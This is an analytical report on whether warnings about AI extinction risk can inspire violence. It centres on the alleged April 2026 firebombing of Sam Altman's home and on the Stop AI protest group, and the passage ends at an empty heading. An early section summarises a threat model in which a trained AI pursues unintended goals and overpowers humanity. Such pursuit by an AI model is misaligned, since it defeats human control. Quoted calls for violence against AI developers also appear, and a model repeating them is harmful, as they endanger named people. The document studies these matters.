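# Whether public warnings about AI can inspire violence, and how writers, researchers and companies should respond

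## What it means for writing to inspire violence

Researchers, executives and authors have warned publicly for several years that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone. Since an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive in April 2026, people have argued over whether such warnings can move a reader to violence. If they can, there is also the question of what the people who write, publish and repeat them should do about it.

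AI-risk writing means books, essays, posts and statements that warn the public of severe harm from AI, up to extinction. It varies widely in length and intensity. The best-known short example is a single sentence, quoted in full in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement was meant to open up discussion of risks that people found hard to voice. Sam Altman of OpenAI therefore signed the kind of warning that is now suspected of inspiring violence. Three years later, prosecutors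 charged Daniel Moreno-Gama with attempted murder over the attack on Altman's home. Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty, as Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) reported in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) express the same fear with far more confidence in their 272-page book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and Nate Soares is its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their argument starts from how companies make AI systems. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system's outputs score well, rather than designing it part by part, and nobody can tell from the finished numbers what the system will pursue once it has more power than it had in training. Evolution favoured humans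 who liked sugar because it gave them energy, but humans then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides no energy. An AI trained to please people could likewise end up pursuing something far from what its makers wanted. If it were also much cleverer than they are, it would take the resources it needed and win, without malice, much as people destroy the orangutan's forest because they want the land.

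Yudkowsky and Soares call for an immediate halt to the development of such systems, and the last part of their book describes the cooperation this would take. Some people who worry about AI disagree with them. A reviewer on the blog Astral Codex Ten puts the chance of extinction below 25 per cent, and guesses that Yudkowsky and Soares's institute puts it at around 95 to 99 per cent.

Warnings also come from inside AI companies. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic (work on making AI systems' goals match what people want), publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall contrasts both men with security specialists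 who see the year's incidents as a faster form of an old computer-security problem. Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling the extinction claim a story imposed by the AI industry.

### From warning to instruction

A text can have five different effects on a reader who later turns violent. Texts about an unsafe dam can illustrate them, since few people have strong feelings about dams.

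| What the text does | Invented example | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies a belief about a danger | "The dam above the town will fail." | Warning |
| Names culprits | "It will fail because the owners skimped on concrete." | Warning with an accusation |
| Approves of violence | "Anyone who hurt the owners would be in the right." | Advocacy of violence |
| Calls for violence | "Somebody should hurt them." | Advocacy of violence, and in some settings incitement |
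| Gives instructions | Where the owners live and how to reach them | Practical help |

Incitement is a narrow category of calls for violence. In US law it means speech intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action, such as shouting to a crowd already at the dam owners' gate to attack. A threat, such as "mend the dam or I will hurt you", is harder to place on the scale. Its writer approves of violence, or at least his own, but he is addressing the victim and may not want anyone else to join in.

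A text can fit one row without fitting the others. A chemistry manual can give instructions without promoting any cause, and a writer can issue the gravest warning while rejecting everything in the rows below it. For example, Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026), thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, but he condemns all violence, even violence that would work. He also expects it to get harder to convey how bad things are without encouraging attacks.

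The 2023 sentence conveys a belief without naming anyone, while Coxon's post names two companies. The book is somewhere between, since its title says "anyone" but its readers know which firms are trying to build the AI it warns about. Unlike an asteroid, AI is being built by particular people, so a reader who accepts the warning can find culprits without the writer's help and decide on his own that force is justified. An act is threat-inspired when someone responds in this way to a danger he read about, without the text telling him to do it. Whether the writer shares the blame is a moral question that depends partly on what the text caused.

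### Four causal claims

"The book inspired the attack" can mean at least four things.

On the strongest reading, the text was necessary, meaning that the man would have stayed at home without it. This is very hard to show for one person and harder still for one book, because the same belief also appeared in podcasts, films and executives' speeches. If he had missed the book in March, he might have heard its argument in April. A whole body of writing may therefore be necessary even if no single item in it is.

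A weaker claim is that the text made an attack more likely. Abrams (2026) argues roughly this in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, writing that apocalyptic talk about AI "may be worsening" political violence because people who expect the world to end tolerate more risk. One attacker's biography cannot settle this claim. Testing it requires comparing people who encountered the text with similar people who did not.

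A text may also influence an attacker's choice of target. In 2012 Floyd Corkins tried to commit a mass killing at the Family Research Council, a conservative group in Washington. Angove (2024) recounts in *Stochastic terrorism* that Corkins picked it because the Southern Poverty Law Center, which tracks extremist organisations, had listed it among anti-gay groups. The list might have determined whom Corkins attacked even if it had no effect on whether he attacked anybody.

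Finally, the text may have given a man only a justification for violence he had already decided on. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, point out that one type of lone attacker closely resembles school shooters and assassins, and suggest that whether he is called a terrorist may depend on how he happens to describe his grievance. On that account, what he read explains the words he used to justify the attack and little else.

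More than one of these can be true of the same attacker. People often offer evidence for one as proof of another, and that evidence is usually a quotation in a manifesto. Such a quotation shows that the attacker had read the text and wanted readers to know it, which is compatible with all four.

### Approving of violence and committing it

The psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko propose a model with two separate pyramids. They reject the idea of a slope on which a reader becomes alarmed, then angry, then approves of violence, then commits it.

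The pyramid of opinion rises from people who do not care about a cause, to sympathisers who believe in it but do not justify violence, to people who justify violence, and finally to people who feel a personal duty to commit it. The pyramid of action rises from people who do nothing, to legal activists, to people who break the law for the cause, and finally to people whose illegal acts target civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and a high place in one does not imply a high place in the other. Someone whom Yudkowsky and Soares persuade has become a sympathiser, which is two levels below feeling a duty to commit violence, and may be taking no action at all.

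The case for keeping the pyramids separate rests mostly on numbers. Polls found that at least 5 per cent of Muslims in the United States and Britain thought suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified. McCauley and Moskalenko project this to about 50,000 adults in each country and compare it with the perhaps hundreds of people who took part in jihadist action. This comparison is the source of their much-repeated figure that 99 per cent of people with radical ideas never act. The figure is rough and drawn from one cause, and fear of AI might not produce the same proportion. But it fits what psychologists find elsewhere. In one survey, about 45 per cent of college students reported suicidal thoughts and 5 per cent had ever made an attempt.

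Some people also join in violence for love of a friend, for status, for revenge or to escape their own troubles, and adopt the ideas associated with it only later, if at all.

Lone attackers are hard for the model to explain, as McCauley and Moskalenko admit, because no group pulls them in and opinion seems to lead straight to action. Many are isolated, depressed and aggrieved, with little to lose, so opinion alone doesn't explain what they do. But McCauley and Moskalenko also describe a rarer, "caring-compelled" type, sociable and even idealistic, who feels other people's suffering so strongly that he comes to think he is obliged to act. Their example is Clayton Waagner, who turned to action as he held his stillborn granddaughter and went on to close abortion clinics across the United States with anthrax threats. If the content of AI-risk writing alone ever drives a reader to violence, that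 reader seems most likely to be someone of this type, who takes literally the claim that everyone will die and cares deeply about it.

### What a ratio of 30 can and cannot show

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 per cent of attackers had read a certain book, compared with 2 per cent of the public. Attackers would then be 30 times as likely as the average person to have read it, but that ratio alone would do little to establish whether the book inspired their attacks.

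In a hypothetical country of 100 million adults, 2 million have read the book. Ten adults commit attacks in a year, and six of them have read it. Readers therefore attack at 30 times the rate of the public as a whole, 3 per million compared with 0.1 per million. Dividing readers' 60% share of attackers by their 2% share of adults gives the same ratio.

Suppose the book influenced readers to attack. Without it, the 2 million readers would have attacked at the same rate as the 98 million non-readers, who committed four attacks. At that rate, 2 million people would commit about 0.08 attacks, so the book would have caused nearly all six of the readers' attacks.

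*Selection.* Now suppose the book had no effect. All ten attackers come from a group of 10,000 people who were already obsessed with AI and drawn to violence. Each year one in a thousand of them attacks, whatever they read. Because of their obsession, 60 per cent have read the book, so the 6,000 readers commit six attacks and the 4,000 non-readers commit four. The ratio is again 30.

| | Influence | Selection |
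|---|---|---|
| Attacks by readers | 6 | 6 |
| Attacks by non-readers | 4 | 4 |
| Attacks if the book had never appeared | about 4 | 10 |

The stories differ only in the bottom row, which nobody can observe. The figures would even fit a book that prevents violence, if it attracted the most dangerous members of the group and dissuaded half of them. To tell the stories apart, researchers would have to compare readers with non-readers who were equally inclined to violence beforehand. Both groups would attack at a rate of one in a thousand in the selection story, but readers would attack more often in the influence story.

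Researchers rarely get a comparison of this sort. McCauley and Moskalenko describe one close to it, in which Bartlett, Birdwell and King (2010) compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 Muslims who had radical views but had stayed peaceful. Both groups distrusted government and hated Western foreign policy. The peaceful radicals were more likely to have joined political protests, gone to university and held a job. Researchers who studied only the terrorists would have found the distrust and hatred, and might well have concluded that these had caused the violence.

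Even in the influence story, only six of the 2 million readers attack anyone, so the police learn almost nothing about a man from knowing that he has read the book. Similarly, Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans thought they were living in the end times, and hardly any of those tens of millions attack anyone over it. But the rarity of attacks doesn't show that the book is harmless, because a very small effect on each reader can still get somebody killed when the readership is very large.

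### The dispute over "stochastic terrorism"

People who speak of stochastic terrorism usually mean this combination of a tiny push and a huge audience. Angove traces the phrase to a risk analyst, Gordon Woo, in 2002, and its present meaning to a pseudonymous 2011 blog post. The post defined it as using mass communication to stir up lone attackers whose acts are "statistically predictable but individually unpredictable". The "stochastic terrorist" is the speaker, not the attacker. A standard example involves Byron Williams, whom police stopped in 2010 on his way to commit murder at the Tides Foundation, a progressive charity. He named the broadcaster Glenn Beck as a main source of his beliefs, and Beck had attacked the foundation on air 29 times in the preceding 18 months.

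Writers disagree about whether the speaker must intend the violence. The blog post placed the speaker's attitude somewhere between callous disregard and deliberate intent. *Stochastic Terrorism and Incitement to Violence* (Amman and Meloy, 2021) includes speakers who are naive about the effect of their words as well as those who fully understand it and hope for violence. Angove objects that a definition that doesn't require intent is far too broad. If the Southern Poverty Law Center described the Family Research Council correctly, such a definition would make it a terrorist for telling the truth, and might do the same to a journalist who exposes a polluter. He proposes, as a necessary condition, that the speech that inspired the attack demonised the target falsely or misleadingly.

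Angove's condition helps assign blame more than it helps identify causes. A true accusation can make an attack more likely, just as a false one can, and Angove accepts that truthful speech may inspire violence. Applied to AI-risk writing, his condition would separate a writer who says on honest grounds that a company's product may kill everyone from one who says its staff are vermin, or want everyone dead. It doesn't settle what to do about an honest warning that turns out to be mistaken, and experts disagree about whether the warning about AI is mistaken.

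The claim that such violence is "statistically predictable" deserves more suspicion than it gets. Predicting a rate requires enough events to measure it, and the textbook cases are single attacks explained in hindsight. A more modest idea is dangerous speech, which the Dangerous Speech Project defines as any expression that can increase the risk that its audience will condone or take part in violence against another group. Susan Benesch, who coined the term, told The Hindu that speech can be more or less dangerous and that it is hard to draw a causal line from speech to action. Applying her term doesn't require forecasting violence or calling the speaker a terrorist.

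### What to ask of each case

Whether a text contributed to an attack depends on the details of the case, starting with the text's exact words. A warning, an accusation and a call to kill are different acts, but press accounts often call all three "rhetoric".

It also matters what the attacker read, and when. A book he opened after choosing his victim could not have influenced that choice. If he read it a year before he showed any interest in violence, it is more plausible that the book influenced him, though he may have read much more inflammatory material in between.

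Whether someone turns to violence also depends on other events in his life, such as a death, a lost job, an illness or a sudden opportunity. McCauley and Moskalenko recount the case of Humam al-Balawi, who killed himself and others at a CIA base in Afghanistan. He had preached jihad online for months but did not act until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. His opinions were already extreme before the move gave him new access.

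It also matters what the people around an attacker did. Friends and forum members can encourage him, argue with him, report him or say nothing. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) asks researchers to study more closely what people believe the wider public thinks, because this belief can encourage or discourage violence. A man who has read only warnings about AI may still have learned from the replies to them that strangers would cheer an attack.

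## The April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, who was 20 at the time and lived in Spring, Texas, of attacking Altman's home. Much of the public account of that night comes from the sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), submitted to a federal magistrate three days later. Alexis Villalobos, an FBI agent who investigates domestic terrorism, had to show only probable cause for an arrest and left out facts not needed for that. The statement is therefore an incomplete account from the accusing side, and no jury had heard it by July 2026.

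At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, according to Villalobos, Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and he ran away. Metro Weekly (2026) reported that security guards put out the flames before they did much damage and that nobody was hurt.

At about 5:00 a.m. he allegedly reached OpenAI's headquarters, roughly three miles away, and hit its glass doors with a chair. Security staff told investigators that he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police recognised and arrested him, according to Mission Local (2026). He was carrying more incendiary devices and a document.

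Cameras filmed a man at both places, and Villalobos concluded from the footage that it was the same man. The defence has not publicly disputed much of this. KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held* reports that Diamond Ward, Moreno-Gama's public defender, said "Daniel's actions" seemed to come from an acute mental health crisis. She and the prosecutors disagree about what he intended and why he did it, which are also the points that matter for whether anything he read inspired him.

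### The document

In a part titled "Your Last Warning", Moreno-Gama wrote that he had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman. The wording suggests that he wrote it before the attack, without knowing how it would end. He listed names and addresses of people who seem to be chief executives, board members and investors of AI companies. He wrote that if he was going to call on others to kill, he had to "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere in my message". *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) adds that he asked others to join his movement.

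Another part, on the danger from AI, is titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". The document ends with a letter to Altman in case he survived, telling him to take his survival as a divine sign that he should redeem himself. On the day of the attack, Moreno-Gama apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college in Texas.

This one document covers all five rows of the dam example. It contains a warning, an accusation against named people, a call to kill them and the addresses a follower would need. The 2023 statement, Yudkowsky and Soares's book and Coxon's post go no further than the first two rows. If Moreno-Gama took his warning from writing of that kind, he added the rest himself or got it somewhere else.

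The document is imperfect evidence of his motives. He wrote it to recruit people, so he would have chosen reasons he expected to persuade them, and these may differ from his own. He said he attacked partly so that readers would believe what he wrote.

It is also hard to trace Moreno-Gama's reading from what the authorities have released. The part on extinction is the most likely to show whose arguments he had absorbed, but Villalobos quotes only its title and summarizes the rest in one sentence. The agent's statement does not mention any book, essay or author that he had read.

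### What he said and wrote beforehand

Some of the earliest evidence that Moreno-Gama was interested in violence comes from a journalist. In *I Spoke to the Man Accused of Trying to Kill Sam Altman*, Mills (2026) recounts how he and his colleagues found Moreno-Gama some months before the attack, while working on *The Last Invention*, a podcast about the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what human minds do). Moreno-Gama was posting on the Discord chat server of a protest group called Stop AI, under the username "Butlerian Jihadist". In Frank Herbert's *Dune* novels, the Butlerian Jihad is the war in which humans destroyed their thinking machines.

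In one post he asked the group whether he would get banned for talking about violence. A reporter on the podcast messaged him privately to ask him to elaborate, and he replied that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs". He was referring to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with fatally shooting the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in New York in December 2024.

In January 2026, Mills interviewed Moreno-Gama, a 19-year-old who worked part-time and took community college classes. Moreno-Gama told Mills he feared that AI would soon make humanity extinct. Mills placed him in a small, hard-line camp because his posts suggested he thought the time for violence had come.

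His question about getting banned is hard to interpret. He may have been looking for people who agreed with him, testing what he could get away with, or hoping to argue about the ethics of violence. He evidently suspected that the group had a rule against discussing it. In the exchange that Mills describes, he also raised violence himself, so he probably did not first get the idea from the reply to that post, though he may have picked it up elsewhere. His reply to the reporter is harder to dismiss. Still, many people joked about Mangione online, and a reader in January could not have known that this remark was different.

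Moreno-Gama also posted 34 messages on the public Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause the development of the most powerful AI systems. His lawyer, Ward, calls him "a kind, hard-working person" who had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger from AI (Rodriguez, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home*). Ward and Mills could both be right. McCauley and Moskalenko's two-pyramid model separates actions from opinions, so a person can engage only in legal activism while already approving of violence. If both accounts are accurate, Moreno-Gama was in that position in January and had moved to the top of both pyramids by April.

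The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Substack account in Moreno-Gama's name that had published essays over the preceding months, some of them about the risk of human extinction. His authorship was unconfirmed when reporters found the essays. When a reporter asked about the account on 13 April, Matt Cobo, who was then running the FBI's San Francisco office, said investigators still had work to do on that material. If Moreno-Gama wrote the essays, they cover the months in which, according to prosecutors, he went from talking about violence to planning it. Their dates could show whether his view of the danger grew more extreme over that time or stayed the same while something else changed.

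His movements in the last few days before the attack are better documented. He checked into a San Francisco hotel on 6 April, spent the night of 8 April in Redding, in the far north of California, and came back on 9 April, according to records that the *San Francisco Chronicle* obtained and Maxwell (2026) relays in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. The authorities have not explained the trip to Redding.

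*The New Yorker*'s critical profile of Altman is unlikely to have prompted Moreno-Gama's trip to California. SFist (2026) noted that the attack came in the same week as the profile, but Moreno-Gama was in San Francisco by the Monday of that week, so he had probably decided to travel before he could have read it. The profile may still have strengthened his resolve or helped him choose Altman from the people he had listed.

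### Explanations for the attack

Moreno-Gama's own explanation is that AI was about to wipe out humanity, and many early reports led with it. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) quoted his words about "our impending extinction" under a headline that called him an "AI doomer". There is good evidence that he believed this. He expressed it to Mills three months before the attack, when he had no criminal case to think about, and again in the document.

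It is much less clear where the belief came from. He could have got it from a book, a podcast, a forum or the executives themselves, since Altman also signed the 2023 statement. People who join a server called Stop AI are usually worried about AI already, so his fear may have led him there rather than started there. A list of writers he admired would have the same problem, because people tend to admire writers who express what they already think. Letters, drafts or search records that showed him changing his mind as he read would be better evidence.

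His belief that AI may kill everyone explains his interest in AI companies, but it does not fully explain the attack, because many people share that belief and have never attacked anybody.

Mangione's example may fill part of that gap. Even if a warning about AI never mentions killing a chief executive, a reader could get the idea from a famous case. Moreno-Gama made the connection himself in the "Luigi-ing" remark, months before the attack, and the document he allegedly carried is addressed to possible imitators and lists executives as targets. But the evidence is one short remark in a private message. Villalobos does not mention Mangione, and "Luigi-ing" may have been just a handy word for an idea Moreno-Gama already had. Mangione's alleged crime also had nothing to do with AI. If his example did matter, it was one of at least two influences on Moreno-Gama, and the writers of extinction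 warnings had no part in it.

There is little evidence that Moreno-Gama was isolated, although youth and isolation are a popular explanation for lone attackers. He was barely out of his teens, worked part-time in a pizzeria and spent time in online groups of strangers. But his parents said they were trying to get him treatment, and he was willing to talk to a reporter about his fears. Police also wondered whether he had help. According to Maxwell, they were trying in June to identify a young woman who had phoned the hotel on 8 April to ask for a late checkout on his behalf. She may have had nothing to do with the attack. If she was involved, he was not a lone attacker, and investigators would have to ask what the two had said to each other.

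The defence attributes the attack to mental illness. In The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home*, the suspect's parents say he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems. Ward first spoke of an acute mental health crisis. By July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, a loss of touch with reality, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). He was receiving treatment by then. Ward has also said that he is autistic, but autism would not explain an attack like this, and she blames the crisis.

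Prosecutors and the FBI stress that the attack looks deliberate. Cobo called it "not spontaneous", and the trip from Texas, the list of names and the prepared letter to Altman all support him. But planning is weaker evidence against the defence's account than it may seem, because someone in a psychotic state can make plans, sometimes elaborate ones, around a false belief. The timing could count against Ward's explanation, because Moreno-Gama was already talking about violence against technology executives before or around the time of the January interview. If his illness began in March, it can't have caused that interest, though it may have led him to act on it. If it began the previous autumn, it might explain both the interest and the attack. His parents said only that the problems were recent.

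Mental illness and writing about extinction could both help explain the attack, although people often argue as if one ruled out the other. A psychotic person's fears usually draw on things he has read or heard. Respected scientists believe that AI may kill everyone, so the belief isn't a delusion in itself. A sick man could start from that belief and lose the doubts and ordinary restraints that keep other believers from acting. The writing would then have shaped the attack, and the illness would explain why he attacked when nearly everyone else with the same belief did not.

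The criminal cases may never settle how much each factor contributed. Prosecutors emphasise the document because they need to prove what he intended. Ward has reason to emphasise the illness because her job is to reduce his responsibility. Neither side has to establish which book or post first frightened him.

### What the record supports

AI-risk writing was probably necessary for the attack in a weak sense, because someone who had never met the idea that AI could end humanity would have been unlikely to attack an AI executive for that reason. But that applies to the warnings as a whole and doesn't single out any of them. The record doesn't support the stronger claim that people who blame "the doomers" usually make, which is that the attacker would have stayed peaceful without the warnings. If he was psychotic in April, he might have fixed on another danger and another victim, or he might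 have harmed nobody, and no evidence made public so far shows which would have happened.

Moreno-Gama's case alone also cannot show that the warnings raised the chance of an attack. That would require a comparison with similar young men, equally unwell and equally taken with Mangione, who had never come across writing about human extinction from AI. His biography is equally consistent with Abrams's view that apocalyptic talk makes violence more likely and with the view that a few people become violent each year and pick up whatever fear is current.

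The evidence is strongest on Moreno-Gama's choice of target. He spoke of "tech CEOs" months beforehand, listed people connected with AI companies, and allegedly went from Altman's home to OpenAI's offices. His beliefs about AI very probably determined what kind of person he attacked, but it is less certain that a text did. Floyd Corkins, by contrast, picked his targets from a published list. Altman runs the company behind ChatGPT and is probably the best-known person in the industry, so anyone who decided to attack an AI executive would have thought of him without help from a writer.

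The remaining possibility is that he wanted to hurt someone anyway and found his justification afterwards. The public evidence leans slightly against this. In Mills's account, his interest in violence is already about technology companies, and his parents say he had no history of harming people. There is no sign of an earlier grudge or cause to which he later attached a theory about AI. But his parents are hardly neutral, and Mills met him at 19, when the relevant history might have been years old. Ruling this possibility out would require a much fuller picture of his adolescence.

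If the allegations are true and he had learned of the danger by reading, this was a threat-inspired act, since Villalobos names no text that told him to attack. The writers who had warned him would then have contributed to his view of the world, and perhaps to his choice of victim. His case can't settle the moral question of whether their argument also logically leads to violence, because people draw conclusions from books that the books don't support.

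### The gunfire two days later

On 12 April there was gunfire near the same house. Metro Weekly described it as a separate shooting that was still under investigation, and Audacy's *OpenAI CEO's home hit with gunfire, Molotov cocktail* also described two separate attacks. Moreno-Gama cannot have fired the shots, because police had arrested him on 10 April and he was in jail. The complaint against him, which Villalobos swore the day after the shooting, does not mention it.

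Police are still investigating the shooting, and no motive has been established. It therefore can't yet count as evidence about AI-risk writing, or as a case of contagion, where publicity for one attack prompts another. To show contagion, investigators would need evidence at least that whoever fired knew about the firebombing and meant to aim at Altman's home. Metro Weekly's statement that the house had "been targeted twice" makes the events sound like a campaign before that evidence is available.

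OpenAI issued a statement on 13 April, after prosecutors had filed the charges against Moreno-Gama. Gold (2026) reports in *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home held without bail* that the company welcomed "a good faith debate" about AI and said there was no place in a democracy for violence against anyone, whichever lab they worked for. The statement does not attribute the gunfire to opponents of AI, although it is easy to misread as a comment on both incidents.

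On 12 April, the day of the shooting, a housekeeper found a gun in a hotel room registered to Moreno-Gama, according to Maxwell. The gun had no apparent connection to the shooting. The federal firearms charge against Moreno-Gama, which dates from 10 April, refers to the Molotov cocktail, not to this gun or the shooting. US law counts an incendiary device as a "firearm" for the purposes of registration.

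### The two prosecutions

Moreno-Gama faces one case in California's courts and another in the federal courts, over the same events.

| | California | Federal |
|---|---|---|
| Main charges | Attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard, attempted arson, attempted criminal threats | Attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, possession of an unregistered firearm |
| Possible sentence | 19 years to life | 5 to 20 years for the first charge, up to 10 for the second |
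| First steps | Not guilty pleas on 5 May 2026 | Complaint on 13 April, first court appearance on 1 May |

ABC Color's *Joven acusado de intentar matar al director de OpenAI, Sam Altman* (2026) reports about a dozen state charges in all. The dispute over them began at the first hearing, on 14 April, when Ward called the case "a property crime, at best". She pointed out that nobody was injured and that the visible damage was to a gate, and she accused the prosecutors of exploiting a vulnerable young man's illness to win favour with a billionaire. Brooke Jenkins, San Francisco's district attorney, answered that it was a "targeted attack on Mr. Altman" and that her office would have brought the same charges whoever the victim was.

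Attempted murder requires an intent to kill and a direct step towards doing so, but nobody has to be hurt. The document is central to the state's case because in it the man who threw the bomb wrote that he was trying to kill Altman. Without it, prosecutors would have to infer his intent from the fire at the gate, and by early May officials had not said whether Altman was even at home. The defence could still argue that the man was acutely psychotic and did not form the intention that his words seem to express.

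Federal prosecutors have also raised the possibility of treating the case as domestic terrorism. Craig Missakian, the US attorney in San Francisco, said in April that this would require evidence that Moreno-Gama acted to change public policy or to coerce government and other officials. The passages that the authorities have quoted are aimed at executives and possible followers, and contain nothing about what the government should do. Investigators may have found more in the rest of the document, in the Substack posts or at his home in Texas, which the FBI searched on 13 April.

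Judge Kenneth Wine ordered Moreno-Gama held without bail in April and postponed his arraignment, the hearing at which a defendant answers the charges. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reported that his lawyers had asked for the delay. When Moreno-Gama appeared again on 5 May, Ward entered the not guilty pleas for him and asked for a mental health evaluation, which the judge granted.

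In June his lawyers were seeking mental health diversion, a California procedure that lets a judge suspend a prosecution while the defendant gets treatment and dismiss the charges if the treatment goes well. On 8 July the court heard that he had a qualifying diagnosis. Ward told reporters afterwards that the defence was not pursuing diversion for the time being.

That diagnosis is not a ruling on why he acted. It is only one of the conditions for diversion, and a judge would still have to consider what part the disorder played in the offence and whether treating him outside prison would be safe. Competence to stand trial is a separate question, about whether he can now understand the proceedings and help his lawyer. An insanity defence would raise another, about whether he understood in April what he was doing or that it was wrong.

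At the July hearing, the judge set the state case's preliminary hearing for 19 August, after Moreno-Gama had asked for more time. Prosecutors must then show a judge enough evidence to justify a trial. Ward said the district attorney's "false narrative" would be exposed there or later in the case. If the case goes to trial, both sides will have reason to present more of Moreno-Gama's writing, including the pages on extinction that Villalobos summarized in one sentence.

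## Two groups concerned about AI: Stop AI and the Zizians

Moreno-Gama posted on the chat server of a group called Stop AI. Five months before the attack on Altman's home, members of the group came to fear that one of its founders would hurt people at OpenAI. A second group, the Zizians, formed among Californian readers of some of the earliest writing on extinction risk, and prosecutors have charged several people linked to it with murder. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has long criticised AI-risk campaigners, cites both groups in Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* (2025) as examples of where talk of imminent doom can lead.

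### Stop AI and its rule of non-violence

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), they bonded over the idea of direct action, which PauseAI does not allow. PauseAI US says its leaders refused to let the two men do things like chain themselves to OpenAI's doors, so the men founded Stop AI, which allowed such protests. Kirchner had worked as an electrical technician and a food courier, and spent four months in a homeless shelter after moving to San Francisco from Seattle. Reichstadter was a jeweller who had already protested over the climate and abortion. Stop AI stayed small, with four full-time members and about 15 volunteers according to a count cited by Weiss-Blatt.

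Stop AI's members want a permanent worldwide ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. They took their methods from climate groups such as Extinction Rebellion and blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices several times in 2024 and 2025, expecting arrest. Their rule of non-violence also prohibited damaging property, so they could chain a door shut but not smash it.

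Wynd Kaufmyn, a lead organiser, went on trial in 2026 over a blockade of OpenAI's headquarters in February 2025. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that her lawyer would argue necessity, a defence that excuses breaking the law to prevent a more serious harm. Kaufmyn explained the blockade partly by quoting Altman, who had said the worst case for AI was "lights out for all of us". She later became the first person jailed over a protest against AI, according to International Business Times UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026).

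The necessity defence and the argument for violence both assume that ordinary rules can be broken when a company is about to kill everyone. Stop AI's members therefore needed another reason to go no further than a blockade. Their moral reason was that, as they wrote, they wished no harm on anyone, including the people building superintelligence. They also had a practical reason, and liked to cite research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, which suggests that non-violent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. But the practical reason would hold only as long as a member thought the campaign was working, and Stop AI had had very little success.

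The founders did not always write in the spirit of the rule either. In September 2024 Reichstadter wrote that if people took precautions proportional to the danger, many AI developers "would have a bullet put through their head". In terms of the dam example, this is advocacy of violence or very close to it. Kirchner's public demands were milder. On a podcast that October he said he was willing to die for the cause, but he wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with attempted murder.

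### Kirchner's break with the group

On 28 October 2025 the members elected Matthew Hall as leader. Hall preferred a more hopeful message than Kirchner's, and he later told a reporter he thought this had made Kirchner feel "betrayed and scared". At a planning meeting on 16 November, Kirchner argued with the others over the wording for a demonstration and walked out. According to Hall, Kirchner demanded access to the group's money that evening and punched him several times in the head when he refused. Hall went to hospital and later showed the reporter his discharge form. The reporter could not reach Kirchner for comment.

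Kirchner was apologetic the next morning but complained that the movement was going too slowly. Hall remembers him saying "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal report, reports that Kirchner told a friend much the same thing at their last meeting. The friend may have been Hall, so both accounts may come from the same person.

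Stop AI members phoned the San Francisco police, but the call had no effect. The group expelled Kirchner and blocked his access to its money. Members were still in touch with him on the evening of Thursday 20 November, and at that point they did not believe he was an immediate danger or had a weapon.

Just before 4 a.m. on Friday, Kirchner posted that he was no longer part of Stop AI. He missed a court hearing that day over one of the blockades, so the judge issued a warrant for his arrest, as KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist groups criminal trial* (2025) reported. Members went to his flat and found it unlocked, with his laptop and phone still there and his bicycle gone. They called the police again and contacted security staff at the major American AI companies. At least one other AI risk campaigner also phoned the companies.

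### The lockdown and the alleged threat

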